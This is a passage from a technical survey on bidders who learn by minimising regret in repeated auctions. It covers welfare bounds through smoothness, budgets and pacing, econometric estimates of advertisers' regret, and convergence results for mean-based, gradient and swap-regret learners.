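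Their first application is a market in which several items sell at once in separate first-price auctions and each bidder wants only one. The value-maximising assignment of items is a bad benchmark, since one departure can change what every player should receive. Lykouris and colleagues therefore group values into levels a factor of 1 + ε apart and assign items greedily, highest level first. When there are ties, the current holder keeps the item. This assignment changes rarely enough for players to learn their part in it, and it achieves at least 1/(2(1 + ε)) of the best possible value. The auctions can lose another half. If p is at most

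C' ρ² ε² / ln(KT),

total expected welfare is at least 1/(4(1 + 3ε)) of the optimum. Here ρ is the smallest positive value when the largest is 1, and C' is a constant that depends on ε, ρ and the learning algorithm. The result also requires average optimal welfare to be at least ρ per item.

The limit on p does not depend on the number of players or items, so in a large market many players may change in every round. By contrast, if every change were announced and all players restarted their learning, p would have to be of order ε²/n. In markets with a large supply of each item, Lykouris and colleagues raise the guarantee to almost half of the optimum, with a limit on p that shrinks only with a power of log n.

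The constants are more restrictive. For one item, with ρ = ε = 0.1, bids in hundredths and C = 2, p can be at most about 3.4 × 10^−10, so players must stay for about three billion rounds on average. Keyword advertisers may well stay for the 34 days this takes at one auction per millisecond, but at one auction per minute it would take over 5,000 years. With these values, the theorem guarantees only 19% of optimal welfare.

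### Budgets

The definition of regret assumes that a bid in one round doesn't affect which bids are possible in the next. Most advertisers have budgets, so what they spend in one round may limit what they can bid later.

Suppose a bidder values each item at 1, has a budget of 100 for 1,000 rounds of a first-price auction, and can bid in multiples of 0.1. The highest rival bid is 0.05 in half the rounds and 0.45 in the other half, in random order.

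| Fixed bid | Average payoff per round, ignoring the budget | Items won with the budget | Total payoff with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 500 | 450 |

A bidder who minimises regret round by round would learn to bid 0.5 and run out of money after 200 rounds. Bidding 0.1 does much better, even though it leaves half the budget unspent. Bidding 0.5 in a random ninth of the rounds and 0.1 in the rest does better still, using the whole budget and earning about 456. But under the usual formula this bidder's regret stays at 0.044 per round, because the formula compares its earnings with those from bidding 0.5 in every round, which the budget does not allow. Sensible bidders with budgets can therefore violate the no-regret condition, and the theorem then does not apply to them.

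The usual repair is to charge the bidder more than the nominal price for its money. If each unit spent counts as 1 + μ, the payoff from winning becomes

v − (1 + μ)b = (1 + μ)( v/(1 + μ) − b ),

so the bidder behaves like one without a budget whose value is v/(1 + μ). In the example, μ = 1/9 gives an effective value of 0.9. A bid of 0.5 then earns 0.4, and a bid of 0.1 earns 0.8 half the time, which is the same. The bidder is willing to mix the two bids in the proportions that exhaust its budget, and it has no regret in terms of the adjusted payoffs.

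Bidders rarely know the right μ in advance. Pacing algorithms learn it by raising μ when the bidder spends faster than planned and lowering it when the bidder spends more slowly. If every bidder's μ settled, the theorem would apply to an auction with the effective values. Until then, a bidder's effective value depends on its past spending, which depends on everyone's earlier values and bids. Earlier rounds then help predict the next effective value, as they do when values persist. Since one bidder's μ affects the prices that others pay, each bidder's adjustments may cause others to adjust, and the multipliers may keep changing.

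Rounds are also linked when bidders reinvest their profits. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study this in asset markets, where investors want their wealth to grow as fast as possible and take prices as given. Payoffs are changes in the logarithm of wealth, so a difference in total regret corresponds to a ratio of wealth. If an investor's total regret over T rounds exceeds a competitor's by ln T, its wealth relative to that competitor's falls by a factor of T. After a million rounds, this extra regret averages only 0.000014 per round, but the investor's relative wealth has fallen to a millionth of its starting level.

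Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives if and only if its total regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. Investors with regret of order ln T meet the usual no-regret condition, yet they disappear from a market that contains a Bayesian learner whose finite list of possible models includes the correct one. If the list omits the correct model, the Bayesian disappears instead. These results concern investment markets, but the same concern applies to auction bidders who fund future bids from past winnings. The convergence theorem assumes a fixed group of bidders, and vanishing average regret does not guarantee that they all remain in the auction.

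### Evidence on bidders' regret

Real bidders' regret is hard to measure because their values are private. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) estimate values and regret together from bids in Microsoft's search-advertising auctions. These are generalised second-price auctions, which rank advertisers by bid multiplied by a quality score and charge each advertiser, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The method assumes that each advertiser's unknown value per click stays fixed throughout.

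The auction data show how many clicks any fixed bid would have brought and at what cost. Suppose an advertiser received 100 clicks a day for $40. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $60, which is better only if a click is worth more than $1. A lower one would have brought 70 clicks for $22, which is better only if a click is worth less than $0.60. If these are the only alternatives, the advertiser has no regret if a click is worth between $0.60 and $1.

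Suppose the advertiser changed its bids clumsily and paid $55 for the same 100 clicks. The higher bid would then have earned more than its actual bids at any value above $0.25, and the lower bid would have earned more at any value below $1.10, so the advertiser has regret whatever its value. Its regret is smallest at $0.76, where either alternative would have earned $10.20 more per day. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the data the rationalizable set. They prove that this set is convex and can be estimated almost as accurately as values can be when Nash equilibrium is assumed. Under mild conditions on the auction data, the error after N auctions shrinks like (log N / N)^(1/3), compared with N^(−1/3) in earlier work that assumed equilibrium.

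Nekipelov and colleagues find that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. In each advertiser's account, some listings (pairs of a keyword and an advertisement) have tiny regret, as if the bids were best replies. The larger remaining group has regret spread out far from zero, and they conclude that advertisers are still learning how to bid on these listings. Listings with more regret relative to value tend to have bids further below the estimated value, though the correlation is slight.

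This is mixed support for the no-regret condition. A bidder in a long learning phase may eventually reach low regret, but these data can't distinguish it from one that never will. The method also tends to understate regret, because it uses the value that gives the advertiser the lowest regret in the rationalizable set. If the advertiser's value really is fixed, its true regret is at least as high as the estimate.

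Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, later tested the method in a controlled experiment with advertising auctions where values were known, because the Microsoft data gave no way to check the estimated values. They found a bias in the estimates that depended on the participant's type and suggested ways to correct it. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applies the same definition of regret to six markets and, for each market, plots the rationalizable sets of nine of the bidders who changed their bids most often. These plots provide little evidence about bidders who rarely change their bids.

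The theorem requires measuring regret separately for each value. The method instead holds the value fixed, which can hide the mistakes that matter. For example, the earlier bidder with values 1 and 0.4 always bid 0.5 against a highest rival bid of 0.45. From the bids alone, the method would find no regret at any fixed value of 0.5 or more, although the bidder paid more than its value in half the rounds. If the bidder corrected this mistake by bidding 0 when its value was 0.4, the method would find no regret only at a fixed value of 0.5, which the bidder never has.

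Zhang cites a more recent econometric framework by Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), which also uses the weaker comparison, with a bidder who takes the same action whatever their information. A direct test of the theorem's condition would require a record of each bidder's value in every round. An experiment could provide this by assigning new values before each auction.

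## How much welfare the limit guarantees

In many auction formats, convergence to the set of BCCE limits how much welfare is lost. It does not determine who wins the item in any given round, because the set can be large and play may drift inside it. Welfare is the winner's value, which equals the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue, since payments only move money between them. OPT(v) is the highest value in the profile v. The price of anarchy is the ratio of optimal welfare to welfare in the worst equilibrium, so a price of anarchy of 1.58 means that every equilibrium achieves at least 63% of the optimum. The bounds below are shares of the optimum.

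### Smooth auctions

Most of these bounds come from a property called smoothness, which Roughgarden introduced for games and Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, adapted to auctions. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every value profile v, each bidder i has an alternative bid a_i*(v), possibly random, such that for every bid profile b

Σ_i u_i(a_i*(v), b_-i; v_i) ≥ λ OPT(v) − μ R(b),

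where R(b) is the seller's revenue. The left-hand side adds up what each bidder would earn by switching alone. If revenue is low, the bidders must therefore have profitable alternatives. These may depend on everyone's values but not on anyone's bids.

Now fix the values and take any CCE. No bidder gains by committing to a fixed bid, so no bidder gains by committing to a random one either. The bidders' total expected payoff is therefore at least λ OPT − μ E(R). Adding revenue to both sides gives a bound on welfare W:

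E(W) ≥ λ OPT + (1 − μ) E(R).

If μ ≤ 1, the last term is not negative, and welfare is at least λ OPT. If μ > 1, note that any bidder can bid 0 and avoid a loss, so payoffs are not negative on average and E(R) is at most E(W). Replacing E(R) by E(W) gives E(W) ≥ (λ/μ) OPT. Both cases fit into one formula:

E(W) ≥ λ/max(1, μ) · OPT.

Syrgkanis and Tardos also let the alternative depend on the bidder's own current bid. They need this for sequential auctions, where a bidder should act as before until the right item comes up. A bidder who commits to a fixed bid can't do that, so their more general theorem covers correlated equilibria but not coarse correlated equilibria.

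### First-price and all-pay auctions

Roughgarden and colleagues begin with a bidder who bids half its value v in a first-price auction. Let p be the highest bid in the original profile, which is also the seller's revenue. The bidder earns v/2 if it wins, and if it loses, it earns 0 and p is at least v/2, so it earns at least v/2 − p in both cases. The auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, and every CCE achieves at least half the optimal welfare.

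A random bid improves the factor. Syrgkanis and Tardos let the bidder with the highest value v draw a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − x), while everyone else bids 0. Higher bids leave less profit but come up more often, and the two effects cancel. If the highest rival bid is p, the expected payoff is

∫ (v − x) · 1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where x runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p is above that range, the bidder earns 0, which is more than the formula requires. The auction is therefore (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, and the guarantee rises to about 63%. On a grid of bids, the bidder can round x up to the next allowed bid, which costs at most one grid step.

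No other random bid gives a larger λ with μ = 1. Suppose v = 1 and the rival bids at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), as in the low-revenue CCE of Feldman and colleagues. No bid earns more than 1/e on average against this rival, whose average bid is 1 − 2/e. A random bid that earned at least λ − p against every rival bid p would earn at least λ − (1 − 2/e) on average here, so λ can't exceed 1 − 1/e.

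In an all-pay auction, suppose the bidder with the highest value, v, draws its bid uniformly between 0 and v, and let p be the highest competing bid. If p is at most v, the bidder wins with probability 1 − p/v and pays v/2 on average, so its expected utility is v/2 − p. If p exceeds v, it loses v/2 on average, which is better than v/2 − p. Revenue is the sum of all bids, so it is at least p. The all-pay auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, which guarantees at least half of the optimal welfare.

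### Imaginary rivals

With private values, a bidder doesn't know the whole profile v, so they can't always tell which alternative to use. In the all-pay auction, for instance, only the bidder with the highest value should bid more than 0. If everyone drew a random bid between 0 and their own value, bidders with lower values could lose money, and the sum of payoffs could fall below the required level.

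Hartline and colleagues solve this in their Theorem 12 with the imaginary rivals mentioned earlier. Bidder i, with value v_i, draws a value profile w from F and acts as if its rivals' values were w_-i. In an all-pay auction with values 1 and 0.4, a bidder with value 0.4 bids 0 whenever its imaginary rival has value 1. If the real rivals use strategies s_-i, the bidder's expected payoff is

E_{v,w}( u_i(a_i*(v_i, w_-i), s_-i(v_-i); v_i) ).

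The real value v_i and the imaginary value w_i have the same distribution, and both are independent of everyone else's real and imaginary values. Swapping their names therefore leaves the expectation unchanged:

E_{v,w}( u_i(a_i*(w), s_-i(v_-i); w_i) ).

Now all n alternatives refer to the same profile w, and s(v) is simply some profile of bids. Smoothness applies to every combination of w and v, so the payoffs add up to at least

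E( λ OPT(w) − μ R(s(v)) ) = λ E(OPT) − μ E(R).

This is the smoothness inequality for the agent normal form, with the same λ and μ. Since a BCCE is a CCE of that game, its expected welfare is at least λ/max(1, μ) times E(OPT). The factors of 63% for first-price auctions and 50% for all-pay auctions carry over.

Bidders don't need to know F, because only the proof draws imaginary rivals from it. For a bidder with value v_i, this procedure amounts to a lottery over fixed bids. The lottery's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from those bids, so it can't exceed the payoff from the best of them, and the regret condition already compares the bidder with that best bid. The proof also averages over values, so the welfare bound needs only small total regret, although convergence to the BCCE set needs small regret at every value.

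### When rivals' bids depend on the bidder's value

The swap of v_i and w_i requires the rivals' bids to be independent of v_i. This holds in a BCCE because the draw of strategies is independent of the values and the values are independent of one another. In a coarse Bayesian solution, however, bids may depend on the whole value profile, so the swap fails just as it does with correlated values. This is why Hartline and colleagues need the conditional-independence restriction.

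In some games, welfare can be lower when the mediator knows all the players' types. *The power of mediators* (2025) studies valid utility games, in which extra contributions to welfare have diminishing returns and each player earns at least what it adds to welfare. With independent types, smoothness guarantees at least half the optimal welfare in every BCCE. In Bayesian solutions, where the mediator knows all the types, welfare can fall to 0.441 of the optimum or lower, even though players may deviate after hearing their recommendations. With correlated types, welfare can fall to a share of order 1/√n of the optimum even in Bayes-Nash equilibria.

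The semi-smoothness condition of Caragiannis and co-authors avoids the problem by requiring each bidder's alternative bid to depend only on that bidder's own value, so the proof needs no swap. The semi-smoothness inequality holds for every profile of values and bids, so it also holds on average under any joint distribution over them.

The first-price auction has an alternative of this kind. Let every bidder, not just the one with the highest value, draw a bid with density 1/(v_i − x). Nobody bids above their value, so nobody can lose money, and the bidder with the highest value still earns at least (1 − 1/e) OPT − p. The 63% guarantee therefore covers correlated values and coarse Bayesian solutions. It doesn't even need the convergence theorem. Adding up the recorded rounds gives

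(1/T) Σ_t W^t ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (1/T) Σ_t OPT(v^t) − (1/T) Σ_i R_i^tot(T),

where W^t is welfare in round t, apart from at most one grid step for rounding. This holds for every sequence of values, including the persistent values that kept the earlier record of play away from the BCCE set.

Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that semi-smoothness is much more restrictive than smoothness and fails when several items are sold at once in separate auctions. Suppose Alice wants one of two items and values them equally, while Bob wants only one particular item. Alice should bid on the item Bob doesn't want, so her choice depends on his values. If their values are independent, she can draw values at random from the distribution of Bob's values and bid as if they were his. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that the factor of 1 − 1/e still holds for any number of simultaneous first-price auctions with independent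 values, provided that the items don't complement one another.

The factor 1 − 1/e is the best possible for simultaneous auctions, even in a Nash equilibrium with known values. Roughgarden and colleagues give an example with n bidders and n items, where each bidder wants any one item and may bid on only one. In the symmetric equilibrium, bidders choose items at random, so some items may receive no bids. Each item sells with probability 3/4 when there are two bidders, and this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

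### What "almost surely" adds

Like convergence, the welfare guarantee of Hartline and colleagues holds with probability one: long-run average welfare is at least λ/max(1, μ) times the long-run average of the optimum. A bound on expected welfare would be weaker because it would allow welfare to fall below this level in some histories. For example, if learning led to 30% of the optimum in half of all histories and 100% in the other half, the expected share would be 65%, above the first-price bound, but a seller who runs only one history would have an even chance of ending up with 30%.

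The guarantee still concerns average welfare over many rounds. Welfare in individual rounds can keep falling below the guaranteed level forever, as long as those rounds are rare enough or the shortfalls are small enough.

### How tight the first-price bounds are

With known values, Feldman and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction is fully efficient. Coarse correlated equilibria can be much less efficient, and the bound of 1 − 1/e is exact if bidders may bid above their values. They credit the first such example to Syrgkanis's thesis.

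In a simple example, two bidders with values 1 and 0 submit identical bids in each round, drawn from the bid distribution of the low-revenue CCE. The bidder with value 0 wins when the common bid is 0, and the bidder with value 1 wins otherwise. (The intended winner can add a tiny amount to avoid a tie.) The common bid is 0 with probability 1/e, so the bidder with value 1 gets the item in only about 63% of rounds. That bidder earns 1/e on average, and no fixed bid would earn more. The other bidder often bids above its value but never pays anything, so it has no regret either.

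If nobody bids above their value, the exact bound for known values rises to about 0.814. Let the stronger bidder have value 1 and the weaker one value v. The stronger bidder can always win by bidding just above v, so it must earn at least 1 − v on average. More generally, neither bidder can gain by switching to any fixed bid, which limits how often the price can be low. Feldman and colleagues find the lowest welfare possible under these constraints. In the worst case, v is about 0.726 and the weaker bidder wins about 68% of the time. The stronger bidder still earns 0.274 on average, as much as it would by always outbidding its rival, because it wins at low prices.

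Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values have a better guarantee. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) proves that they achieve at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5%) of the optimal welfare, and that no higher bound is possible. Jin and Lu (2022), in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*, construct auctions whose only equilibrium achieves barely more than this fraction, so selecting the best equilibrium would not improve the guarantee.

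With correlated values, the bound for Bayes-Nash equilibria falls back to 1 − 1/e. Jin and Lu use a slight variation of an example with one bidder whose value is 1 and two others who share the same value. This common value is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)). The two identical bidders compete until they bid their full value. The first bidder earns 1/e from any bid between 0 and 1 − 1/e, so it loses nothing by bidding 0 and winning only when the others' value is 0. Welfare is then 1/e from the first bidder plus 1 − 2/e from the others, for a total of 1 − 1/e.

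The table gives the lowest possible share of optimal welfare in a single-item first-price auction.

| Equilibrium | Values | Overbidding allowed | No overbidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or correlated equilibrium | Known | 1 | 1 |
| CCE | Known | 0.632 | 0.814 |
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Independent | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| BCCE | Independent | 0.632 | Between 0.632 and 0.814 |
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium or BCCE | Correlated | 0.632 | 0.632 |

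Jin and Lu list the remaining gap for BCCE as an open problem. They use a wider definition, in which bids may depend on all the values, but the same range applies to the BCCE that learners approach. The lower end comes from Theorem 12, and the upper end comes from known values, a special case of independent values in which the two definitions agree. With independent values, the guarantee therefore falls from 86.5% in equilibrium to at most 81.4% under no-regret learning, and to 63.2% if the learners may overbid.

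Jin and Lu also prove that the wider set always contains a fully efficient approximate equilibrium. In it, the bidder with the highest value bids the second-highest value. Independent learners can't bid this way because they don't know their rivals' values.

Strong competition improves the guarantee for Bayes-Nash equilibria without overbidding. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the second-highest value is always at least α times the expected highest value, welfare is at least 1 − 1/e + α/e of the optimum. This bound does not extend to no-regret learners. In the worst case of Feldman and colleagues, where the values are 1 and 0.726, the bound would be 0.899, but the CCE achieves only 0.814. The proof relies on competition to keep the winning bid above the weaker bidder's value, but in that CCE the winning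 bid is 0 about 19% of the time.

Typical auctions may do far better than any of these bounds. Trivedi and colleagues simulated a market in which 110 language models bid to answer more than 30,000 prompts. Approximate equilibria achieved 99.2% of optimal welfare. The share was still 98.8% when each bidder chose the strategy that reduced welfare most among those earning at least 95% of its best payoff. The largest loss among four hand-picked groups of four models was 5.1%, in a group with one strong general model and three weaker, specialised ones. The loss was 0.8% when a second general model replaced one of the specialised ones. But the bidders chose their strategies independently, so the simulation doesn't test the correlated play that makes coarse equilibria inefficient.

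### Second-price auctions and overbidding

Second-price auctions have no such guarantee if bidders may bid above their values. Suppose a bidder with value 1 always bids 0, and a bidder with value 0 always bids 1. The second bidder wins and pays nothing. The first bidder could win only by paying 1 for an item it values at 1, so neither bidder has any regret, yet welfare is 0 in every round. Smoothness fails because revenue is 0 and no alternative bid earns a profit, so λ must be 0.

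In a first-price auction, a winner who blocks a rival with a high bid pays that bid, so it counts toward the seller's revenue. In a second-price auction, a winner's high bid can block a rival without costing the winner anything. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore define weak smoothness, which adds a term for the amount winners declared they were willing to pay. The no-overbidding assumption keeps that amount from exceeding the winners' values.

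For a single item, the argument takes only a few steps. Let every bidder's alternative be to bid its own value. This never loses money, and the bidder with the highest value earns at least OPT − p, where p is again the highest bid in the original profile. In any BCCE, the bidders' total expected payoff is therefore at least E(OPT) − E(p). Without overbidding, p is at most the winner's value, which is W. Payoffs are also at most W, because revenue is not negative. Together these give

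E(W) ≥ E(OPT) − E(W),

so welfare is at least half the optimum. The alternative depends only on the bidder's own value, so this bound also holds when values are correlated.

The no-regret condition doesn't imply the assumption that bidders don't overbid. Bidding above one's value never helps in a second-price auction, but it causes no regret as long as the bidder doesn't pay more than the item is worth to it. The restriction has to come from the bidding software or the learning rule.

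## Learning rules that narrow the prediction

The no-regret condition alone does not determine which BCCE to expect, because bidders who follow a suitable schedule can reach any BCCE with rational probabilities. We can narrow the prediction if we know more about how bidders learn, for instance that they drop bids with low average payoffs or adjust their bids in small steps.

### Mean-based algorithms

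A mean-based algorithm rarely plays a bid whose past average payoff is clearly below the best. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, define this as follows. Let α_t(b) be the average payoff that bid b would have earned over the first t rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and let γ_t be a sequence that decreases to zero. If some other bid b' satisfies

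α_t(b') − α_t(b) > γ_{t+1},

then the algorithm plays b with probability at most γ_{t+1} in the next round.

Multiplicative weights, follow the leader and ε-greedy are all mean-based. Follow the leader always plays the bid with the best average. Because it is deterministic, an adversary can foresee its choices, so it cannot guarantee small regret. The ε-greedy rule differs only in a small share ε_t of rounds, when it picks a bid at random, so it has almost the same weakness.

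Mean-based bidders would abandon the earlier scheme, in which two bidders with value 1 always submit the same bid, chosen with equal probability from 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Against a rival who bids this way, using just one of these bids in every round would earn an average of 0.125, 0.203, 0.225 or 0.236 respectively, while always bidding 0.47 would earn 0.265. The bidders earn an average of 0.271 under the scheme only because their bids match in every round, and averages over all past rounds don't reflect this matching. With bids in whole cents, multiplicative weights would be about 600,000 times as likely to choose 0.47 as 0.46 after ten thousand rounds of the scheme.

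Kolumbus and Nisan generalize this result for two players. If the record of play between mean-based no-regret learners converges to a distribution, that distribution is a CCE in which neither player uses a weakly dominated action. Here, an action is weakly dominated if another does at least as well against every action the rival plays in the limit, and better against at least one. For such an action, the gap between its average payoff and the better action's would stay positive, so a mean-based algorithm would play it with vanishing probability.

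In a first-price auction, this leaves only prices close to the lower value w. Suppose the lowest bid that either bidder still uses is b, well below w. If both use b, it can win only in a tie, and bidding one grid step more would win those rounds outright. If only one uses b, it never wins, and that bidder could make a profit in some rounds by bidding close to w. Either way, b is dominated and cannot remain in use. With grid step δ, the bidder with the higher value v must therefore bid between w − 2δ and w + δ, and loses at most a share 2δ/(v − w + δ) of rounds. For values of 1 and 0.5 and bids in whole cents, the price is between 0.48 and 0.51, and the higher-value bidder loses at most 3.9% of rounds.

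The theorem covers two bidders with fixed values and assumes that the record converges. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that this assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative weights.

In second-price auctions, the same approach predicts the winner but not the price. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two multiplicative-weights bidders have values v > w, the higher-value bidder always wins in the limit and bids uniformly between w and v. The lower-value bidder keeps using every bid from 0 to w. Once it always loses, all its bids earn zero, so their weights stop changing and it never learns to bid its full value. In a simulation with values 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27, compared with 0.5 under truthful bidding.

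Selling several items at once can also keep bids from settling. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights bidders with value 1 per click competing for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks and each bidder pays its own bid per click. The bidders outbid each other in small steps until the bids reach about 0.5, when bidding 0 and taking the lower slot becomes better, and then the cycle repeats. Each bidder earns about 0.52 and the seller gets 31% of welfare, compared with 0.50 and 33% in the Nash equilibrium.

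### How many bidders share the top value

Deng and colleagues prove convergence for some first-price auctions instead of assuming it. Each bidder has a fixed whole-number value, bids whole numbers below it, and uses a mean-based algorithm. The result depends on how many bidders have the highest value.

| Bidders with the highest value | Long-run play |
|---|---|
| Three or more | All of them bid v − 1 in almost every round |
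| Two | Both bid v − 1 in almost every round, or both bid v − 2 |
| One | Play may never settle on a Nash equilibrium |

To see why, suppose two bidders each value the item at 4 and can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3. Let P(b) be the share of past rounds in which the rival bid b.

| Bid | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2P(0) |
| 1 | 3P(0) + 1.5P(1) |
| 2 | 2P(0) + 2P(1) + P(2) |
| 3 | P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + 0.5P(3) |

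Bidding 1 is always better than bidding 0, so both bidders learn to avoid 0. Once they almost never bid 0, bidding 2 is better than bidding 1, so they stop bidding 1 as well. But if the rival then always bids 2, bids of 2 and 3 both earn 1, so a bidder can settle on either. Adding a third bidder with value 4 makes 3 the better bid. If both rivals bid 2, a bid of 2 wins only a third of the time and earns 2/3 on average, while a bid of 3 still earns 1, so all three bidders end up bidding 3.

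With only two such bidders, the outcome can depend on the algorithm and on chance. Deng and colleagues ran ε-greedy 1,000 times for 2,000 rounds each. Both bidders ended up bidding 2 in 868 runs and 3 in the other 132. In another 1,000 runs with multiplicative weights, both always ended up bidding 3, which gives the seller 50% more than bids of 2. The two equilibria are one grid step apart, so the difference is small on a fine grid.

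Deng and colleagues give an example with a single strongest bidder, in which the values are 10, 7 and 7 and all three bidders follow the leader. The strongest bidder always bids 7, while the other two cycle through (6, 1), (1, 6) and (1, 1). The last pair is not part of a Nash equilibrium, because the strongest bidder could win with a bid of 2. The seller still receives 7 in every round. No bidder has regret, and the strongest bidder earns 3 in every round, while a constant bid of 2 or 6 would earn 2.67 on average.

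Their simulations with values 8 and 6 show similar behavior for randomised algorithms. Under ε-greedy, the stronger bidder usually bids 6, and the weaker one can win only in the rare rounds when its rival experiments, so its best bid is 3. When it drops to 3, the stronger bidder drops to 5, the weaker one returns to 5 to tie, and the stronger one goes back to 6. With multiplicative weights, the stronger bidder seems to settle at 6, but the weaker one's bids had not settled after 20,000 rounds.

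Deng and colleagues prove that three top bidders converge within a time that grows exponentially with the number of bid steps in their value. Their simulations converge much faster. They leave open the case where values change over time.

### Private values after a long exploration phase

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) proves a convergence result for a first-price auction in which two bidders draw private values uniformly from 1/H, 2/H, …, 1, where H is even. For each possible value, the bidders' algorithms compare the average payoff that each bid would have earned over all past rounds. Both bidders bid completely at random for T_0 rounds before learning begins.

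Random bidding gives learning a head start. Against a uniformly random bid, the best reply is to bid about half one's value, which is also the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The proof shows that half the value keeps its lead in average payoff while the rival is learning too. If γ_t is at most 1/(4H³) after the exploration phase, each bidder with value v bids at least v/2 and less than v/2 + 1/H in round t with probability at least

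1 − Hγ_t − exp( −(H − 1)T_0 / (32(4H³ + 1)H⁴) ) · ln t / ln( (4H³ + H)/(4H³ + 1) ).

This requires a very long exploration phase. With ten possible values, reducing the last term to 0.05 at round ten billion takes about 1.7 billion random rounds, or 20 days at one auction per millisecond. The term also grows with ln t, so the bound eventually becomes useless for any fixed T_0, though in this example that takes about 10^200 rounds.

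Feng and colleagues found much faster convergence in simulations with ten values, where two ε-greedy bidders learned to bid close to half their values. Groups of more than two bidders also reached the equilibrium. The bidders kept bidding at random in 5% of rounds, so their average regret did not fall to zero.

For second-price auctions, Feng and colleagues prove that bidders learn to bid their true values, unlike in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation. Besides the exploration phase, their theorem assumes that the highest rival value can be any value on the grid with positive probability. A wrong bid therefore still lowers a bidder's expected payoff after the rivals have become truthful. With fixed values of 1 and 0.5, the weaker bidder then loses the auction whatever it bids, so it has no further reason to correct its bid.

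### Gradient learners

A gradient learner adjusts its bidding probabilities for each value a little after each round. Suppose that at some value it chooses among three bids with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bids' current expected payoffs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In projected gradient ascent with step size 0.5, the learner adds half of each bid's payoff to its probability, which gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35. These add up to 1.3, so it subtracts 0.1 from each and gets 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the subtraction would make a probability negative, the learner moves instead to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

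In experiments by Bichler and co-authors (2021 and 2023), gradient-based learners came close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium in several kinds of auctions. This is hard to explain with standard theory because, as Bürgermeister and colleagues note, first-price auctions lack the monotonicity properties that usually guarantee convergence. The BCCE set does not explain it either, since it can stay large on fine grids when the distribution function of values is convex, meaning high values are more common than low ones.

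Bürgermeister and colleagues therefore define a smaller set, the Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibria (BSCCE). A BSCCE satisfies every BCCE inequality and also rules out gains from certain other changes of bid. Let d(a', a) be the rate at which a change moves probability from bid a to bid a'. The allowed changes have the form

d(a', a) = Q(a', a) + q(a'),

where total probability stays the same, no rate between different bids is negative, and the matrix Q is symmetric. So one part of the rate may depend on the destination alone, and the other must be equal in both directions.

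For example, a bidder can consider swapping two bids, playing 0.4 whenever it would have played 0 and vice versa. With three or more possible bids, it cannot consider a one-way replacement, where it plays 0.4 instead of 0 but also keeps playing 0.4 where it already did. A correlated equilibrium rules out gains from those replacements too, so the BSCCE set lies between the correlated equilibria and the BCCE.

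The earlier BCCE that mixes the quiet and competitive profiles fails the exchange test, so it is not a BSCCE. At value 1, a bidder that exchanged bids of 0 and 0.4 would earn 0.1 more under the quiet profile and the same under the competitive one, where it bids 0.5.

Gradient learners cannot go on missing a gain of this kind. Suppose a bidder plays bids a and a' with probabilities x and x', and their current expected payoffs are u and u'. Exchanging the two bids would gain

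(x − x')(u' − u).

This gain is positive only if the bidder plays the worse bid more often. A gradient step then moves probability towards the better bid and narrows the gap x − x'. If neither probability is close to zero, a step of size η reduces half the squared gap by about η times the gain. The squared gap is between 0 and 1, so it cannot shrink forever, and the gain therefore cannot stay positive on average. A one-way replacement generally has no such bounded quantity.

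Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that every limit of the time-averaged play of projected gradient ascent is a BSCCE if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/√t. The BCCE prediction already applies to projected gradient ascent, which is a no-regret algorithm, and this result narrows it. The theorem assumes exact gradients, which requires bidders to see their expected payoffs, but real bidders see only sampled results. Bürgermeister and colleagues expect noisy learners to behave similarly in the limit but do not prove it.

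A smaller equilibrium set is useful only if it stays close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. When two bidders have values below v with probability v², each bids 2v/3 in the equilibrium of the continuous auction. Bürgermeister and colleagues used linear programming to find the BSCCE furthest from this strategy on grids with spacing 1/ξ. The mean squared distance of its bids from 2v/3 was roughly 1/(10ξ). With ξ = 20, the typical distance is about 0.07, or 1.4 grid steps. For the same kind of value distribution, the furthest BCCE moves further from the equilibrium as the grid becomes finer.

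The evidence that the BSCCE set shrinks is only numerical. The computations cover two bidders with the same value distribution and grids up to about ξ = 30, where the linear program has about 180,000 variables and takes 11 minutes to solve. The set shrinks slowly if the distribution function is strongly convex or if values are almost certain. If both bidders are known to have value 1, correlated equilibria use only the top three bids, but the semicoarse set remains much larger.

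### Swap regret and revenue

Swap regret rules out one-way replacements as well. In the scheme with four common bids, a bidder could raise each bid by one cent and win every round. It would then earn

(0.99 + 0.53 + 0.35 + 0.26)/4 = 0.5325

on average, almost twice its actual 0.271. Its swap regret is therefore about 0.26 per round, even though its external regret is slightly negative.

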